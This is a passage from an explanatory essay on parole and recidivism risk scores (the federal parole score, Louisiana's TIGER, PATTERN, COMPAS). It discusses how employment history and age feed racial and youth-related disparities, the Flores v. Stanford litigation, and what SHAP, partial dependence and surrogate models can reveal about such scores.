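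The Commission's own chronicle, Hoffman's *History of the Federal Parole System* (2003), gives reasons for the new score as a whole but no separate reason for dropping employment. It reports that the six-item version predicted as well as the old one and promised to be easier to score and more consistent between scorers. An abstract of Hoffman (1983), *Screening for Risk*, lists five grounds for comparing the two versions: validity, stability, reliability, simplicity and ethical concerns. The board's researchers had already raised ethical concerns in 1974, when they left out arrests that had not led to a conviction. These arrests predicted failure, but the researchers thought it ethically doubtful to hold them against a person. They kept employment in that version.

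Concerns about reliability would be enough to explain why the Commission dropped the employment item. To score it, an official had to establish what a person had been doing for two years and decide what counted as verification, whereas convictions were already on file. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the Commission as having ruled that using employment was unfair to the poor, though it may have thought so.

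The history shows that a parole score can drop employment and keep its accuracy. It is less clear how much the employment item had contributed, because the Commission changed other items at the same time, including adding age at the current offence. A notice in the Federal Register (1995) later proposed giving age a larger role, with extra credit for people who were 41 or older at the time of the offence, but the Commission never restored the employment item.

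### TIGER, from rehabilitation to parole

Louisiana, by contrast, has a score that includes work history, and in 2024 it made that score a condition of getting a parole hearing.

The score is called TIGER, for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. It grew out of a 2014 federal initiative to help states reduce their prison populations. The sociologist Ed Shihadeh and the lawyer Keith Nordyke, both at Louisiana State University (LSU), developed it with the state's corrections department using a $1.75 million federal grant. Nordyke told ProPublica that the aim was to identify the people most likely to reoffend and "flood them with services", such as addiction counselling, therapy and job training.

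TIGER was also first used to argue for releasing prisoners. According to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), an article on the university's website, the state's earlier tool had 13 questions and rated the great majority of prisoners medium risk. Shihadeh said that as a result almost no one was released. TIGER scored most prisoners towards the low end of the risk scale. Andrew Hundley, who had received a life sentence for a murder he committed at 15, was one of the first to benefit. He won parole in 2016 with the help of a low TIGER score that the tool's makers had calculated specially for his hearing. The corrections department adopted the tool for all prisoners in 2018, and the parole board began to consult it.

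LSU puts TIGER's accuracy at 80 per cent or more, up from 62 per cent for the old tool, based on 15 years of records covering more than 100,000 releases. The article does not define accuracy, though the figures depend on the definition. It also reports that 42 per cent of people on parole returned to prison within five years, so a tool that predicted success for everyone would be right 58 per cent of the time. The article does not give the points for each item, so readers cannot use it to work out how much a poor work record counts against a prisoner.

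ProPublica lists the inputs as the crimes a person committed, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. Nothing a person does in prison can improve the score. Relying on a person's history made some sense for a tool meant for deciding who needed help. A man with no work history needs job training whether or not that history is his fault, and under the original plan a high score would have got him the training.

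### The 2024 law

Jeff Landry became governor of Louisiana in January 2024 after campaigning against early release, and called a special session of the legislature on crime. One of the resulting laws abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed their crime after 1 August 2024. Another allows people already in prison a parole hearing only if TIGER rates them low risk. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, although not all of them would otherwise have qualified for parole. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses a risk score to exclude people automatically.

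Calvin Alexander was one of the prisoners excluded. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his hearing, due in September 2024, prison officials wrote to tell him that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Decades earlier he had broken his parole on a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew, and past violations weigh heavily in the score.

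Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record, but his hearing came in 2021. He was serving 40 years for drug offences and for carrying a gun, and his parole had been revoked twice. The prison warden praised his efforts to overcome addiction and noted that he kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member asked whether the score might be wrong, and Allen said it was. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was working full time as a truck driver and had not broken the terms of his parole.

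Allen's case shows that the board used to have information about a prisoner that TIGER lacks, and sometimes acted on it. Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on the board until 2024, said that he gave more weight to a person's conduct and completed programmes than to a moderate score. Other members refused anyone who was not low risk even before the law required it. Allen's success doesn't prove that TIGER misjudged him, since many people with a moderate rating stay out of prison.

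Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, objects specifically to the use of work history. People from poor communities do not have the same job opportunities as people from affluent ones, so in her view the tool "suggests that poor people should be less eligible for parole than wealthier people". She makes a related point about drug convictions, saying that Black and white people use illegal drugs at about the same rate, but heavier policing leads to more convictions among Black people. Black people make up nearly two-thirds of Louisiana's prisoners, more than double their share of the state's population.

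The chain from schooling to hiring to the work record supports Stevenson's premise, but how many people lose a hearing because of it depends on TIGER's weights. TIGER might have rated Alexander moderate on his parole violation and convictions alone, in which case removing work history would not have helped him.

Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the bill, defended it on grounds of efficiency, telling a Senate committee that hopeless petitions were taking up the board's time and delaying the prisoners who most deserved release. A cut-off does save time, but the board's caseload had been shrinking, with 40 per cent fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. Efficiency is also a better argument for hearing low-risk prisoners first than for never hearing the others. Sheryl Ranatza, who chairs the board, argued instead that the governor's reforms would improve public safety.

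### What happened to parole afterwards

In the two years before Landry took office, the board held 1,785 hearings and released 858 people. In his first two years it held 714 and released 185, according to a later analysis by ProPublica and Verite News. Much else changed besides the algorithm, so it may not explain the whole 78 per cent drop in releases.

The share of hearings that ended in release fell from 48 to 26 per cent. TIGER determines who gets a hearing, so it cannot directly explain the drop. If anything, a pool made up only of low-risk prisoners should have had a higher release rate. At the earlier rate, the board's 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases, not 185.

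Two other changes probably account for much of that difference. The law now requires a unanimous vote, whereas a majority used to be enough for some prisoners, and Landry has appointed five of the seven members. Two of his appointees vote for release in only about 21 per cent of cases. One of them, the former sheriff Steve Prator, kept Tyrone Charles in prison by casting the only vote against him. Charles had served three decades of a 50-year sentence for armed robbery.

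The fall in hearings also has several causes. Prisoners must now go three years, instead of one, without a disciplinary offence before they can apply. A 2017 law that expanded eligibility had produced a temporary surge in hearings, which was already over. And the low-risk rule was in force for only about 17 of Landry's first 24 months. The most direct evidence of the score's effect is that the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' ratings between 1 August and 13 December 2024. That count excludes prisoners who never had a hearing scheduled.

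LSU credits TIGER with helping to reduce the prison population by almost a quarter between 2017 and 2021, but the 2017 law was expanding parole in the same years, so some of the decline may be due to the law.

### The objection to retroactive punishment

The US Constitution forbids *ex post facto* laws, which include laws that increase the punishment for a crime after a person has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that the Louisiana law appears to do this. Courts have traditionally treated the chance of parole as part of a sentence, and the law takes that chance away from people who had it when they committed their crimes. They cannot regain it through good conduct, because nothing they do in prison lowers the score.

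When Congress abolished federal parole for new crimes, it planned to close the Parole Commission in 1992, although many prisoners would still be serving sentences under the old law. According to Hoffman, removing or reducing their eligibility for parole would have raised a serious *ex post facto* issue, so Congress kept extending the Commission's life.

Louisiana's best reply is that the board could always have refused Alexander parole, so he has lost only a chance of release. The Supreme Court has not treated that as a complete answer. In *Garner v. Jones* (2000), a case about longer gaps between parole hearings in Georgia, it asked whether a new rule creates a significant risk that a person will spend longer in prison than under the old one. A prisoner can show this from the rule itself or from how it works in practice. The answer can differ from one prisoner to the next. In *Sellmon v.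 Reilly* (2008), the Parole Commission had judged prisoners under guidelines that took effect after their crimes, and a federal court ruled for some of them and against others.

A challenge to the Louisiana law would therefore depend partly on how often the old board released people with moderate scores. Allen's case shows that it sometimes did. If it did so regularly, a letter like the one Alexander received would be strong evidence that the law had increased punishment. The state could argue that the law had changed little for him if such releases were rare.

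## Age as an input

Risk tools use three facts about age. Current age is a person's age at the assessment. Age at the offence is their age when they committed the crime that put them in prison. Age at first arrest (in some tools, first conviction or first commitment to a correctional facility) is their age when the justice system first recorded them. Carlos Flores, for example, was 17 when he took part in a fatal robbery in New York in 1981 and 54 when he left prison in 2018. His current age rose by 37 years, while his age at the offence stayed the same. He had no earlier record, so his age at first arrest was probably also 17.

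A tool that uses only current age, as PATTERN now does, would give Flores far fewer points at 54 than at 17. A tool that uses only age at first arrest would give him the same points for the rest of his life. COMPAS uses both ages.

### What age at first arrest records

A birth certificate establishes a person's current age, which no official can change, but age at first arrest depends on both what the person did and whether the police caught them. Suppose that boys in two neighbourhoods each commit one minor offence a year from the age of 14, and that police catch half of these offences in one neighbourhood and a fifth in the other. The average age at first arrest will be 15 in the more heavily policed neighbourhood and 18 in the other, even though the boys behaved identically. By their eighteenth birthdays, 94 per cent of the boys in the first neighbourhood will have been arrested, compared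 with 59 per cent in the second.

Age at first conviction also depends on prosecutors and legislators. *A Realistic and Meaningful Opportunity for Release* (Bialek, 2025) describes how youth crime rose in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and how 49 American states made it easier to try children in adult courts between 1992 and 1999. The number of people tried as adults for crimes committed under 18 had already risen by 71 per cent between 1985 and 1994, and Black children were more likely than white children to be transferred to adult court. A burglary at 16 might therefore have left only a juvenile record in 1985 but an adult conviction in 1995. A tool that uses age at first adult conviction would record an earlier start for the second burglar.

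Age at first arrest resembles employment history more than it resembles current age. Race can affect it through policing and decisions about which court hears a case, so it can be a proxy for race even in the causal sense. It may still predict rearrest because some people who are arrested young did start offending early and often, but the record does not distinguish them from people who were merely caught early.

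### How rearrest falls with age

The US Sentencing Commission followed more than 25,000 federal offenders for eight years after they left prison or began probation in 2005. In *The Effects of Aging on Recidivism Among Federal Offenders* (2017), it reported that about 68 per cent of those under 21 at the start were rearrested, compared with 13 per cent of those aged 65 or older.

Age also added information beyond the criminal record. Among people in the lowest of the federal system's six criminal history categories, police rearrested 53 per cent of those under 30 and 11 per cent of those aged 60 or older. In the highest category, the figures were 90 and 38 per cent. Young people with little or no record were rearrested more often than the oldest people with the longest records. One reason is that a man of 24 with five convictions received them all within a few years, while a man of 60 with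 the same number may have received his decades ago.

The weights in PATTERN are similar. Age ranks second to criminal history on the men's general scale but first on the men's violent scale, where it can add up to 20 points, compared with 15 for criminal history.

These comparisons are between people of different ages, so they do not show exactly how one person's risk changes over time. Part of the decline in arrests may also reflect a decline in stops, if officers stop young men more often than older men who behave the same way. But the effect would have to be very large to account for a fall from 68 to 13 per cent.

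### How a neutral age item produces a racial gap

PATTERN applies the same age item to every race, but the groups' average points differ because some groups in federal prison are younger than others. The National Institute of Justice published the age distribution of the men released in fiscal year 2019, so the averages can be worked out by multiplying the points for each age band by the share of men in it. For white men the sum is:

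(10.2% × 0) + (18.4% × 7) + (26.7% × 14) + (34.3% × 21) + (7.2% × 28) + (3.2% × 35) = 15.4 points

| Men released in fiscal year 2019 | Under 30 | Over 50 | Average points for age | Average total score | Reoffended within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.4% | 28.6% | 15.4 | 29.8 | 43.2% |
| Black | 21.0% | 12.0% | 19.4 | 42.8 | 50.0% |
| Hispanic | 29.9% | 10.8% | 21.1 | 33.7 | 42.3% |
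| Asian | 13.1% | 21.3% | 17.0 | 22.9 | 27.7% |
| Native American | 28.5% | 10.1% | 21.0 | 45.6 | 72.4% |

Black men's total scores average 13 points higher than white men's. Age accounts for 4.1 of those points (about 31 per cent) and criminal history for 6.6 (about half). Hispanic men average 5.7 more points than white men for age but only 3.9 more in total, so without the age item their average score would be 1.8 points lower than white men's.

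A score can produce this kind of gap even if it is accurate for everyone. Suppose that 60 per cent of people under 30 and 30 per cent of older people are rearrested, whatever their race. If 10 per cent of one racial group and 30 per cent of another are under 30, the groups' rearrest rates will be 33 and 39 per cent. If the score were based on age, the groups' averages would differ by the same six points. Removing age would give everyone the same score, which would be too high for older people in both groups and too low for younger ones. The National Institute of Justice calls a difference in scores or risk categories "differential impact" and does not treat it as evidence of bias by itself.

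The table doesn't show that PATTERN's age points are correct either. Hispanic men have a higher average score than white men, mostly because they are younger, but they reoffended at a slightly lower rate. The mismatch is wider among women. By the same calculation, Hispanic women average 18.6 points for age and white women 15.2, but 28.2 per cent of the Hispanic women reoffended within three years, compared with 34.2 per cent of the white women.

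Youth may raise the risk of rearrest less for Hispanic prisoners than the scale assumes, or the age points may be right and some other item wrong. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need rearrest rates by age within each racial group, for people who are alike on the other items. The institute's tables give age by race and rearrest by race, but not rearrest by age and race together.

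### Getting older in prison

Men's violent scores fell by an average of three points between their first and last assessments, and ageing accounted for 1.4 of those points (46.7 per cent). It accounted for 32.0 per cent of the fall in men's general scores. For women, ageing accounted for 16.9 per cent of the fall in general scores and 7.1 per cent of the fall in violent scores.

Ageing matters more on the men's violent scale partly because a man can do less to change the rest of that score. Completing programmes can take up to 12 points off his general score but only four off his violent score. These percentages also need careful reading because they are shares of the net change. If a man loses nine points by completing programmes, gains six through disciplinary reports and loses seven by moving into an older age band, his total falls by ten. Ageing then accounts for 70 per cent of the fall,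 even though the programmes took off more points.

The age bands are also uneven. A man who enters prison at 25 loses seven points at 26 and another seven at 30, but his next reduction doesn't come until 41. A man who enters at 30 and serves ten years gets no reduction for age.

The institute found that, among men with the same starting score, each point gained between the first and last general assessments was associated with about 6 per cent higher odds of reoffending. The calculation uses the total change in score, so it does not show whether a point lost through ageing predicts as large a drop in those odds as a point lost through a programme.

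### Youth as an excuse and as a risk

Courts usually treat youth as a reason for leniency. In a series of decisions, the US Supreme Court relied on research showing that adolescents are more impulsive than adults, more easily led by others and less settled in character. *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) banned the death penalty for crimes committed under 18, and *Graham v. Florida* (2010) banned life without parole for crimes committed under 18 that did not involve a killing. *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) banned mandatory life without parole for young people convicted of murder. *Montgomery v. Louisiana* (2016) applied that rule to people already in prison, and allowed states to comply by making them eligible for parole.

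Youth raises a person's risk score. A 17-year-old's impulsiveness makes him less to blame for a robbery than a 40-year-old would be, but it also makes him more likely to commit another while he is still young.

Megan Stevenson, the economist who criticised TIGER's use of work history, and the law professor Christopher Slobogin examined this conflict in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (2018). They reconstructed the COMPAS violence score and attributed more than half of it to age. Their main objection is that the score does not show this. A judge may read "high risk" as a judgement on the person's character and impose a longer sentence, without realising that the label comes largely from the person's youth, which the judge would otherwise have counted in their favour. They want tools to disclose how much age contributes, so that officials can decide whether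 to accept its influence.

A defender of the scores can reply that a judge considers blame when setting the minimum term, while a parole board considers risk when deciding whether to release the person after it. On this view, youth can consistently shorten the minimum term and still delay release. This reply works only if the board considers only risk. New York's board may also refuse parole if release would "so deprecate the seriousness" of the crime as to undermine respect for law. A board that weighs the crime again is considering blame, so it has to consider again how far youth reduces that blame.

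One good argument for using current age is that a parole score is meant to protect public safety, and leaving age out would make it less accurate. But this argument also limits how a board should use the score. If a man's score is high mainly because he is 24, it will probably fall as he gets older, so the board has a reason to review his case again soon and much less reason to treat him as permanently dangerous.

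The reply is weaker for age at first arrest. The Supreme Court's reason for leniency was that most young people grow out of crime, but a person still gets points for an early first arrest at age 50. For someone who has spent decades in prison since adolescence, current age will usually lower the score, while age at first arrest raises it. Whether a tool "counts youth against" such a person depends on which of these measures it uses and how it weights them.

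### *Flores v. Stanford*

Carlos Flores and Lawrence Bartley sued the members of New York's parole board in March 2018, and other prisoners joined them later. All had received life sentences with the possibility of parole for killings committed before they were 18, and they wanted to represent everyone in New York with such a sentence for a crime committed at that age. They wanted the board to base its decisions on how far they had matured and reformed, but did not ask the court to release them.

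Flores was in another room when an accomplice shot an off-duty police officer during the 1981 robbery. The judge gave him a minimum term of 21 years, and he served 37. When the parole board last refused him, in October 2017, he had gone about 25 years without a disciplinary offence and had low COMPAS scores in every category. The board cited "concern for the public safety and welfare" as a reason for the refusal. It granted him parole on his eleventh attempt, in May 2018, two months after he sued.

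At 17, Bartley fired one of 20 shots in a cinema gunfight that killed a bystander. In September 2017 the board praised his "extraordinary effort to give back" and his low COMPAS score, but refused him parole, saying he would probably break the law again. It released him the following spring. According to the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2022), the lawsuit was the only new fact in either case.

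A high risk score cannot explain these two refusals. Of the eight people then suing, only L'Mani Delima had an unfavourable score for reoffending when the board refused him. Delima had killed a man at 13, with a gun he said an older companion had handed him. At 26 he had a high score for "risk of felony violence", and the board had turned him down three times. It released him in 2019, when he was 27.

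One New York regulation requires the parole board to consider "the diminished culpability of youth" and a person's growth since the crime, and another requires it to consider COMPAS scores. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit argue that the board cannot do both properly if its members do not know how COMPAS treats youth. A member might try to make allowance for a man's age at the offence and then rely on a score that is already higher because of it. The argument is therefore broader than a claim that high scores kept the plaintiffs in prison.

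According to the complaint, COMPAS counts several facts against people sentenced as children, including their current age, their age at first offence, contact with the juvenile justice system and not having had a job before prison. Age also affects the employment factor. Demetrius Bennett was imprisoned for a robbery he took part in at 15, when he had been living on the streets and pumping gas and carrying groceries for money. Because a 15-year-old is supposed to be at school, his lack of a steady job is weak evidence of how he would work as an adult.

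The complaint makes these claims "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believed them but had not yet proved them. One example is unconvincing. The complaint attributes Bennett's medium score for felony violence in 2013 to his youth and calls current age one of the most important factors, but he was in his mid-thirties at the time. His age at first arrest or his record in prison could explain the score at least as well.

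#### The 2019 ruling

In September 2019, in *Flores v. Stanford*, Judge Vincent Briccetti denied most of the parole board's request to dismiss the case. The Supreme Court's decisions concerned sentencing, and federal courts disagreed about whether they also governed parole. Briccetti held that they did, because parole boards give people sentenced as children their promised chance of release. The Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishment, therefore applies to the board's decisions about them.

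Briccetti also allowed a claim that the board's procedures were unfair. The plaintiffs alleged that members often did not read the files, sometimes decided before the interview and relied on an algorithm that none of them understood. A judge must assume at this stage that such allegations are true, so the ruling did not find that the board had done any of this or that COMPAS penalised youth. He dismissed a claim that a jury should have decided the facts behind each refusal. He also ruled out an injunction, an order telling the board what to do, so the plaintiffs could seek only a declaration of their rights.

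#### The dispute over the COMPAS materials

To show how COMPAS treats youth, the plaintiffs needed information from Northpointe, the company that sells it. Northpointe had already disclosed that age was an input, but not how much it counted. In February 2021 the court ordered the company to hand over the two regression models behind its general and violent recidivism scales, which would show the weight on each input. The court also ordered it to hand over the data on past offenders that it uses to build its models and to convert raw scores into the results that board members see.

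The plaintiffs' lawyers needed an expert to interpret the models and chose Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin had argued publicly that simple, published models predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, and had said Northpointe should be put out of business. The company objected that giving Rudin its trade secrets would threaten its "very existence". It also argued that the models hardly mattered, since nearly all the plaintiffs had favourable scores.

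In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected both objections. Rudin had never worked for a competitor and had sworn to keep the materials confidential, and the court saw no reason to think a critic of the company would break that promise. The weight on youth was relevant even to plaintiffs with low scores, because all the plaintiffs objected to the board's use of a tool they said was biased against young offenders. Age can affect a person's score even when the total is low, since other answers may have outweighed the points for age.

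Under the ruling, only named lawyers and the approved expert could see the models, and the lawyers could not discuss them even with the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs and other prisoners therefore still could not learn how much their age had counted in their scores.

#### Where the case stands

The plaintiffs asked again in October 2022 to represent everyone in their position. In February 2023 the court refused for the time being and ordered both sides to discuss a settlement. The two sides were in mediation that May, according to *Flores v. Stanford*, a case history in the University of Michigan's Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In June 2026 the Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing, with no relief granted. The case has produced no public finding on whether COMPAS counts youth against people sentenced as children, or on whether the Constitution would forbid it.

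### How other courts have ruled

Other courts have disagreed with Briccetti about parole. Bialek lists federal appeals courts that declined to extend the Supreme Court's decisions to parole hearings, though most of those cases involved people whose sentencing judges had already considered their youth, or parole systems that had since been reformed. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Announces Major Victory in Juvenile Parole Challenge*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, reports that a federal trial court ruled for the state in a similar class action in Florida and that the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the decision. The appeals court's ruling does not bind courts in New York, which is in a different circuit.

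Massachusetts has gone further than New York in helping prisoners contest the evidence. In *Diatchenko v. District Attorney* (2015), its highest court held that people serving mandatory life sentences for murders they committed before turning 18 must have a lawyer at their parole hearings, money to pay an expert and a limited right to have a judge review the result. In New York, according to the *Flores* complaint, the board does not let lawyers speak at parole interviews and provides no money for experts.

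An expert could explain to a board how adolescents mature. If the tool's weights are available, the expert could also show how much of a score comes from current age and how much from an early first arrest. Anyone can do that calculation by hand for a published scale like PATTERN, but a prisoner assessed with COMPAS would also need access to the models, which the *Flores* plaintiffs' lawyers obtained only after nearly three years of litigation.

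## What explanation methods can and cannot reveal

Anyone with PATTERN's scoring guide can see that being under 26 adds 35 points to a man's general score. COMPAS has no public formula, so outsiders have to infer its weights from its results. Even a public model can be hard to read. A boosted model, for example, may add up hundreds of small decision rules, and the effect of a man's age may depend on his criminal record. The methods researchers use to probe such models all describe how a score responds to its inputs, but they do not by themselves show how much of an input's weight is a proxy effect.

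### Changing one input at a time

Partial dependence is the simplest method. To see how a model uses age, an analyst takes the records of, say, 1,000 prisoners and changes every age to 24 but nothing else. The analyst then runs the model on the altered records and averages the scores. Repeating this for ages 25, 26 and so on gives a curve of average score against age. The analyst must be able to run the model but does not need its formula.

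For PATTERN's general scale for men, the curve would be 21 points lower at age 45 than at 24. Every man's score would change by the same amount, because PATTERN adds up its items separately. If a model's inputs interact, the curve can be wrong for everyone because it shows an average effect. For example, if youth adds 20 points for the half of men with long records and nothing for the other half, the curve will show an effect of 10 points.

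The method can also create combinations of features that no real person could have. For example, changing a 60-year-old's age to 24 may put his first conviction before his birth. The developers' data included no such person, so the model's score for him means little. Similarly, changing everyone's work history to "employed" leaves their income and address as they were, so the curve does not show how much a job would reduce their risk.

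In the invented example of 2,000 people leaving prison, the average score would be 0.467 if everyone were marked as unemployed and 0.336 if everyone were marked as employed. The difference of 0.130 equals the model's weight on unemployment. A curve of these averages does not show that 0.030 of that weight comes from leaving group membership out of the model.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

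A prisoner usually wants to know why his own score is high, and an average over 1,000 people cannot show that. Feature attribution methods divide a single prediction among the inputs that produced it. The best known is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It adapts a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. *Pre-AF 13* (2026), a medical paper, uses SHAP to explain a risk score for a heart-rhythm disorder. It describes each input as a player and the model's prediction as the payout.

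The calculation starts from the average score in the population. It then adds the person's facts one at a time and records how far each one moves the average. The size of a move can depend on which facts came before it, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution to input i, and n is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S take the person's own values and the rest vary as they do in the population. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

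Suppose a score uses only age and employment, and the four groups below are the same size. As in Uggen's reanalysis of the 1970s job trial, work makes a difference only for older people.

| Score | Employed | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or over | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Under 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average score is 0.40, and an unemployed man under 30 scores 0.50. If SHAP adds age first, age accounts for the whole 0.10 difference. If it adds unemployment first, each feature accounts for 0.05. SHAP averages the two orders, so it attributes 0.075 of the difference to his age and 0.025 to his unemployment.

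He would still have scored 0.50 if he had had a job, although he might take the attribution to mean that he would have scored 0.475. An attribution divides a total among the inputs and does not show what would happen if one of them changed.

When a score simply adds up its items, the order makes no difference and the formula reduces to:

attribution = weight × (value − average value)

Other attribution methods give the same result for additive models, according to *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026). But the result depends on the comparison group. PATTERN gives the 24-year-old man from the earlier example 35 points for age. His attribution for age is 19.6 compared with White men released in fiscal year 2019, who averaged 15.4 points, and 13.9 compared with Hispanic men, who averaged 21.1. Designers can also make explanations misleading, for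 instance by grouping ages into bands. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that this can change how important age appears in SHAP.

### What attribution misses in the employment example

In the invented employment example, 45 per cent of the 2,000 people were unemployed before prison, and the model without race gives unemployment a weight of 0.130. The attribution to this input is therefore 0.130 × (1 − 0.45), or 0.072, for an unemployed person and 0.130 × (0 − 0.45), or −0.059, for an employed one. The attribution averages 0.020 in group B and −0.020 among the others, so unemployment adds about 0.039 more to group B's average score than to the others'.

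The attribution correctly shows where the gap in scores comes from, but it does not separate out the proxy effect. That effect accounts for about 0.009 of the 0.039 (the 0.030 by which the weight is inflated, multiplied by the 30-percentage-point difference in unemployment).

No attribution of this score could reveal the proxy effect. In a race-neutral version of the example, group membership would add nothing to anyone's risk and unemployment itself would add 0.130. The fitted model, every score and every attribution would be the same, although the proxy effect would be zero. The rearrest records contain the information that distinguishes the two versions, but SHAP does not use them.

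An auditor could try to predict race from the inputs. In the example, a guess based on employment is right 65 per cent of the time. But the guess is equally accurate in the race-neutral version, so this test measures only how well employment could serve as a proxy for race.

An auditor can tell the two versions of the example apart by refitting the model with race included. The weight on unemployment falls to 0.10 in the original version and stays at 0.130 in the race-neutral one. In the refitted model for the original version, unemployment accounts for 0.030 of the difference between the groups' average scores, and group membership accounts for a further 0.10. To refit the model, the auditor needs each person's race and rearrest record as well as the inputs.

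Adding race to the SHAP calculation is not a substitute for refitting the model. Some versions of SHAP fill in missing inputs from people who resemble the person on the known inputs, rather than from the whole population. These versions can attribute part of a score to race even if the model does not use race. For an unemployed man in group B, they would attribute 0.010 to race and 0.062 to unemployment, although the proxy effect in his score is 0.017. They would also attribute 0.010 to race under the race-neutral model, which has no proxy effect.

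### Removing what the inputs reveal about race

An audit of indirect influence alters the inputs instead of dividing the score among them. The auditor changes the inputs just enough that they no longer reveal a person's race, runs the model on the altered records and measures how its output changes. For age, the auditor can assign the same age to people who have the same age rank within their racial group. The youngest tenth of Black prisoners and the youngest tenth of white prisoners would then have the same ages, and each group would keep its order from youngest to oldest.

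Employment has only two values in the invented example, so the auditor has to switch some people's employment status at random. The auditor marks 150 unemployed people in group B as employed and 150 employed people outside it as unemployed, which brings the employment rate to 45 per cent in both groups. Their average scores are then equal, so the auditor attributes the whole 0.039 gap to information about race. That figure includes more than the proxy effect, because 0.030 of the gap would remain in a model with the correct weight.

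Auditors can also measure how much worse the model predicts after the switch, but a loss of accuracy does not prove that employment was acting as a proxy for race. Before the switch, the rearrest rate is 13 percentage points higher among people marked as unemployed than among those marked as employed. Afterwards the difference is seven points. In the race-neutral version the difference also falls, from 13 points to nine, because the switch destroys accurate information about who had a job.

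### Imitating a secret score

All these methods require running the model. Outsiders who have only each person's score and some facts about them can train a second model to predict the scores from the facts. If this surrogate is simple enough to read, its weights can serve as an explanation of the original.

A surrogate can match a score closely while using different facts. Suppose an outsider knows everyone's score and race in the employment example but not their work history. The best surrogate will add 0.039 for membership of group B, although the real model does not use race. Cynthia Rudin, the plaintiffs' expert in *Flores*, opposes explaining opaque models this way when the stakes are high. Rudin (2018) argues that designers should instead build models that people can understand.

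Adding work history to the outsider's data would fix this surrogate, giving unemployment its weight of 0.130 and race a weight of zero. The zero would show that race adds nothing to predicting the score once the other inputs are known. It would not rule out a proxy effect, because the surrogate predicts the score rather than rearrest and would therefore reproduce unemployment's inflated weight. Testing whether leaving out race has changed the other inputs' weights requires a model of rearrest.

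### The reconstruction of COMPAS

The best-known attempts to explain a secret risk score concern COMPAS. In 2016 ProPublica published data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), these defendants had been arrested in 2013 or 2014 and assessed with COMPAS, and the journalists collected records of their later arrests up to the end of March 2016. The county used a COMPAS score designed for parole when deciding whether to release people before trial, but these defendants were not applying for parole.

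ProPublica modelled the scores and reported that, after adjusting for criminal history, later offending, age and gender, Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score for future crime of any kind and 77 per cent more likely to get one for violent crime.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, challenged this result. They added probation records from the county clerk to ProPublica's data and tried to work out the formula. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gave the violent score in this form, without the values of the weights:

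violent score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × education and work + w₅ × history of non-compliance

The researchers had eight of the nine items on history of violence and three of the five on non-compliance. For the general score, they had all four items on criminal involvement but none of the ten on substance abuse. They had none of the 12 items on education and work, which both scores use.

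#### How they isolated age

Rudin and colleagues rejected the usual approach of training a surrogate model on the available data because so many inputs were missing. If age is correlated with the missing inputs, a surrogate will give age some of the weight that belongs to those inputs. Rudin and colleagues make this criticism of Stevenson and Slobogin's reconstruction.

Instead, they looked for the lowest raw score at each age. They assumed that at most ages the data included at least one person with no earlier arrest and no points for anything else. That person's score should come from age alone. If the guide's formula were right, the lowest scores would form a straight line when plotted against age.

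Each extra year of age lowered the score most for young people. On the violent scale, it lowered the score by about 0.205 up to the age of 22, by 0.070 from then until 34, by 0.040 until 48 and by 0.026 after that. A year made about eight times as much difference to a teenager as to a person of 50. The general scale had a gentler curve, falling by 0.056 a year up to 33 and by 0.021 a year after 50. The researchers fitted each curve to data from about 100 people.

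This is good evidence that the relationship with age is not a straight line, but weaker evidence about current age alone. The curve is based on people at their first arrest, when their current age and age at first arrest were the same. It may therefore combine the effects of both, although only age at first arrest depends on policing.

#### What remained after age

Next, the researchers subtracted the age curve from each person's score and tried to predict what was left. Criminal history predicted it surprisingly poorly. Adding race to the other facts improved the predictions only slightly, as the typical errors show:

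| Typical error, in raw score points | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| General score, linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| General score, boosted model | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Violent score, linear model | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Violent score, boosted model | 0.452 | 0.443 |

Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known. However, a noticeable difference between groups can improve prediction only slightly. An average difference of about 0.22 points between two groups of equal size would be enough to produce the improvement in the first row. On the reconstructed curve, about four years of age changes the score of a person under 33 by the same amount.

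The missing answers on education and work limit the conclusion further. If COMPAS penalises unemployment, and unemployment was more common among Black defendants, some of the remaining difference could come from employment. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that the missing parts of the questionnaire may account for much of the score. Their reconstruction therefore provides much more information about age than about employment.

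#### The dispute over ProPublica's regression

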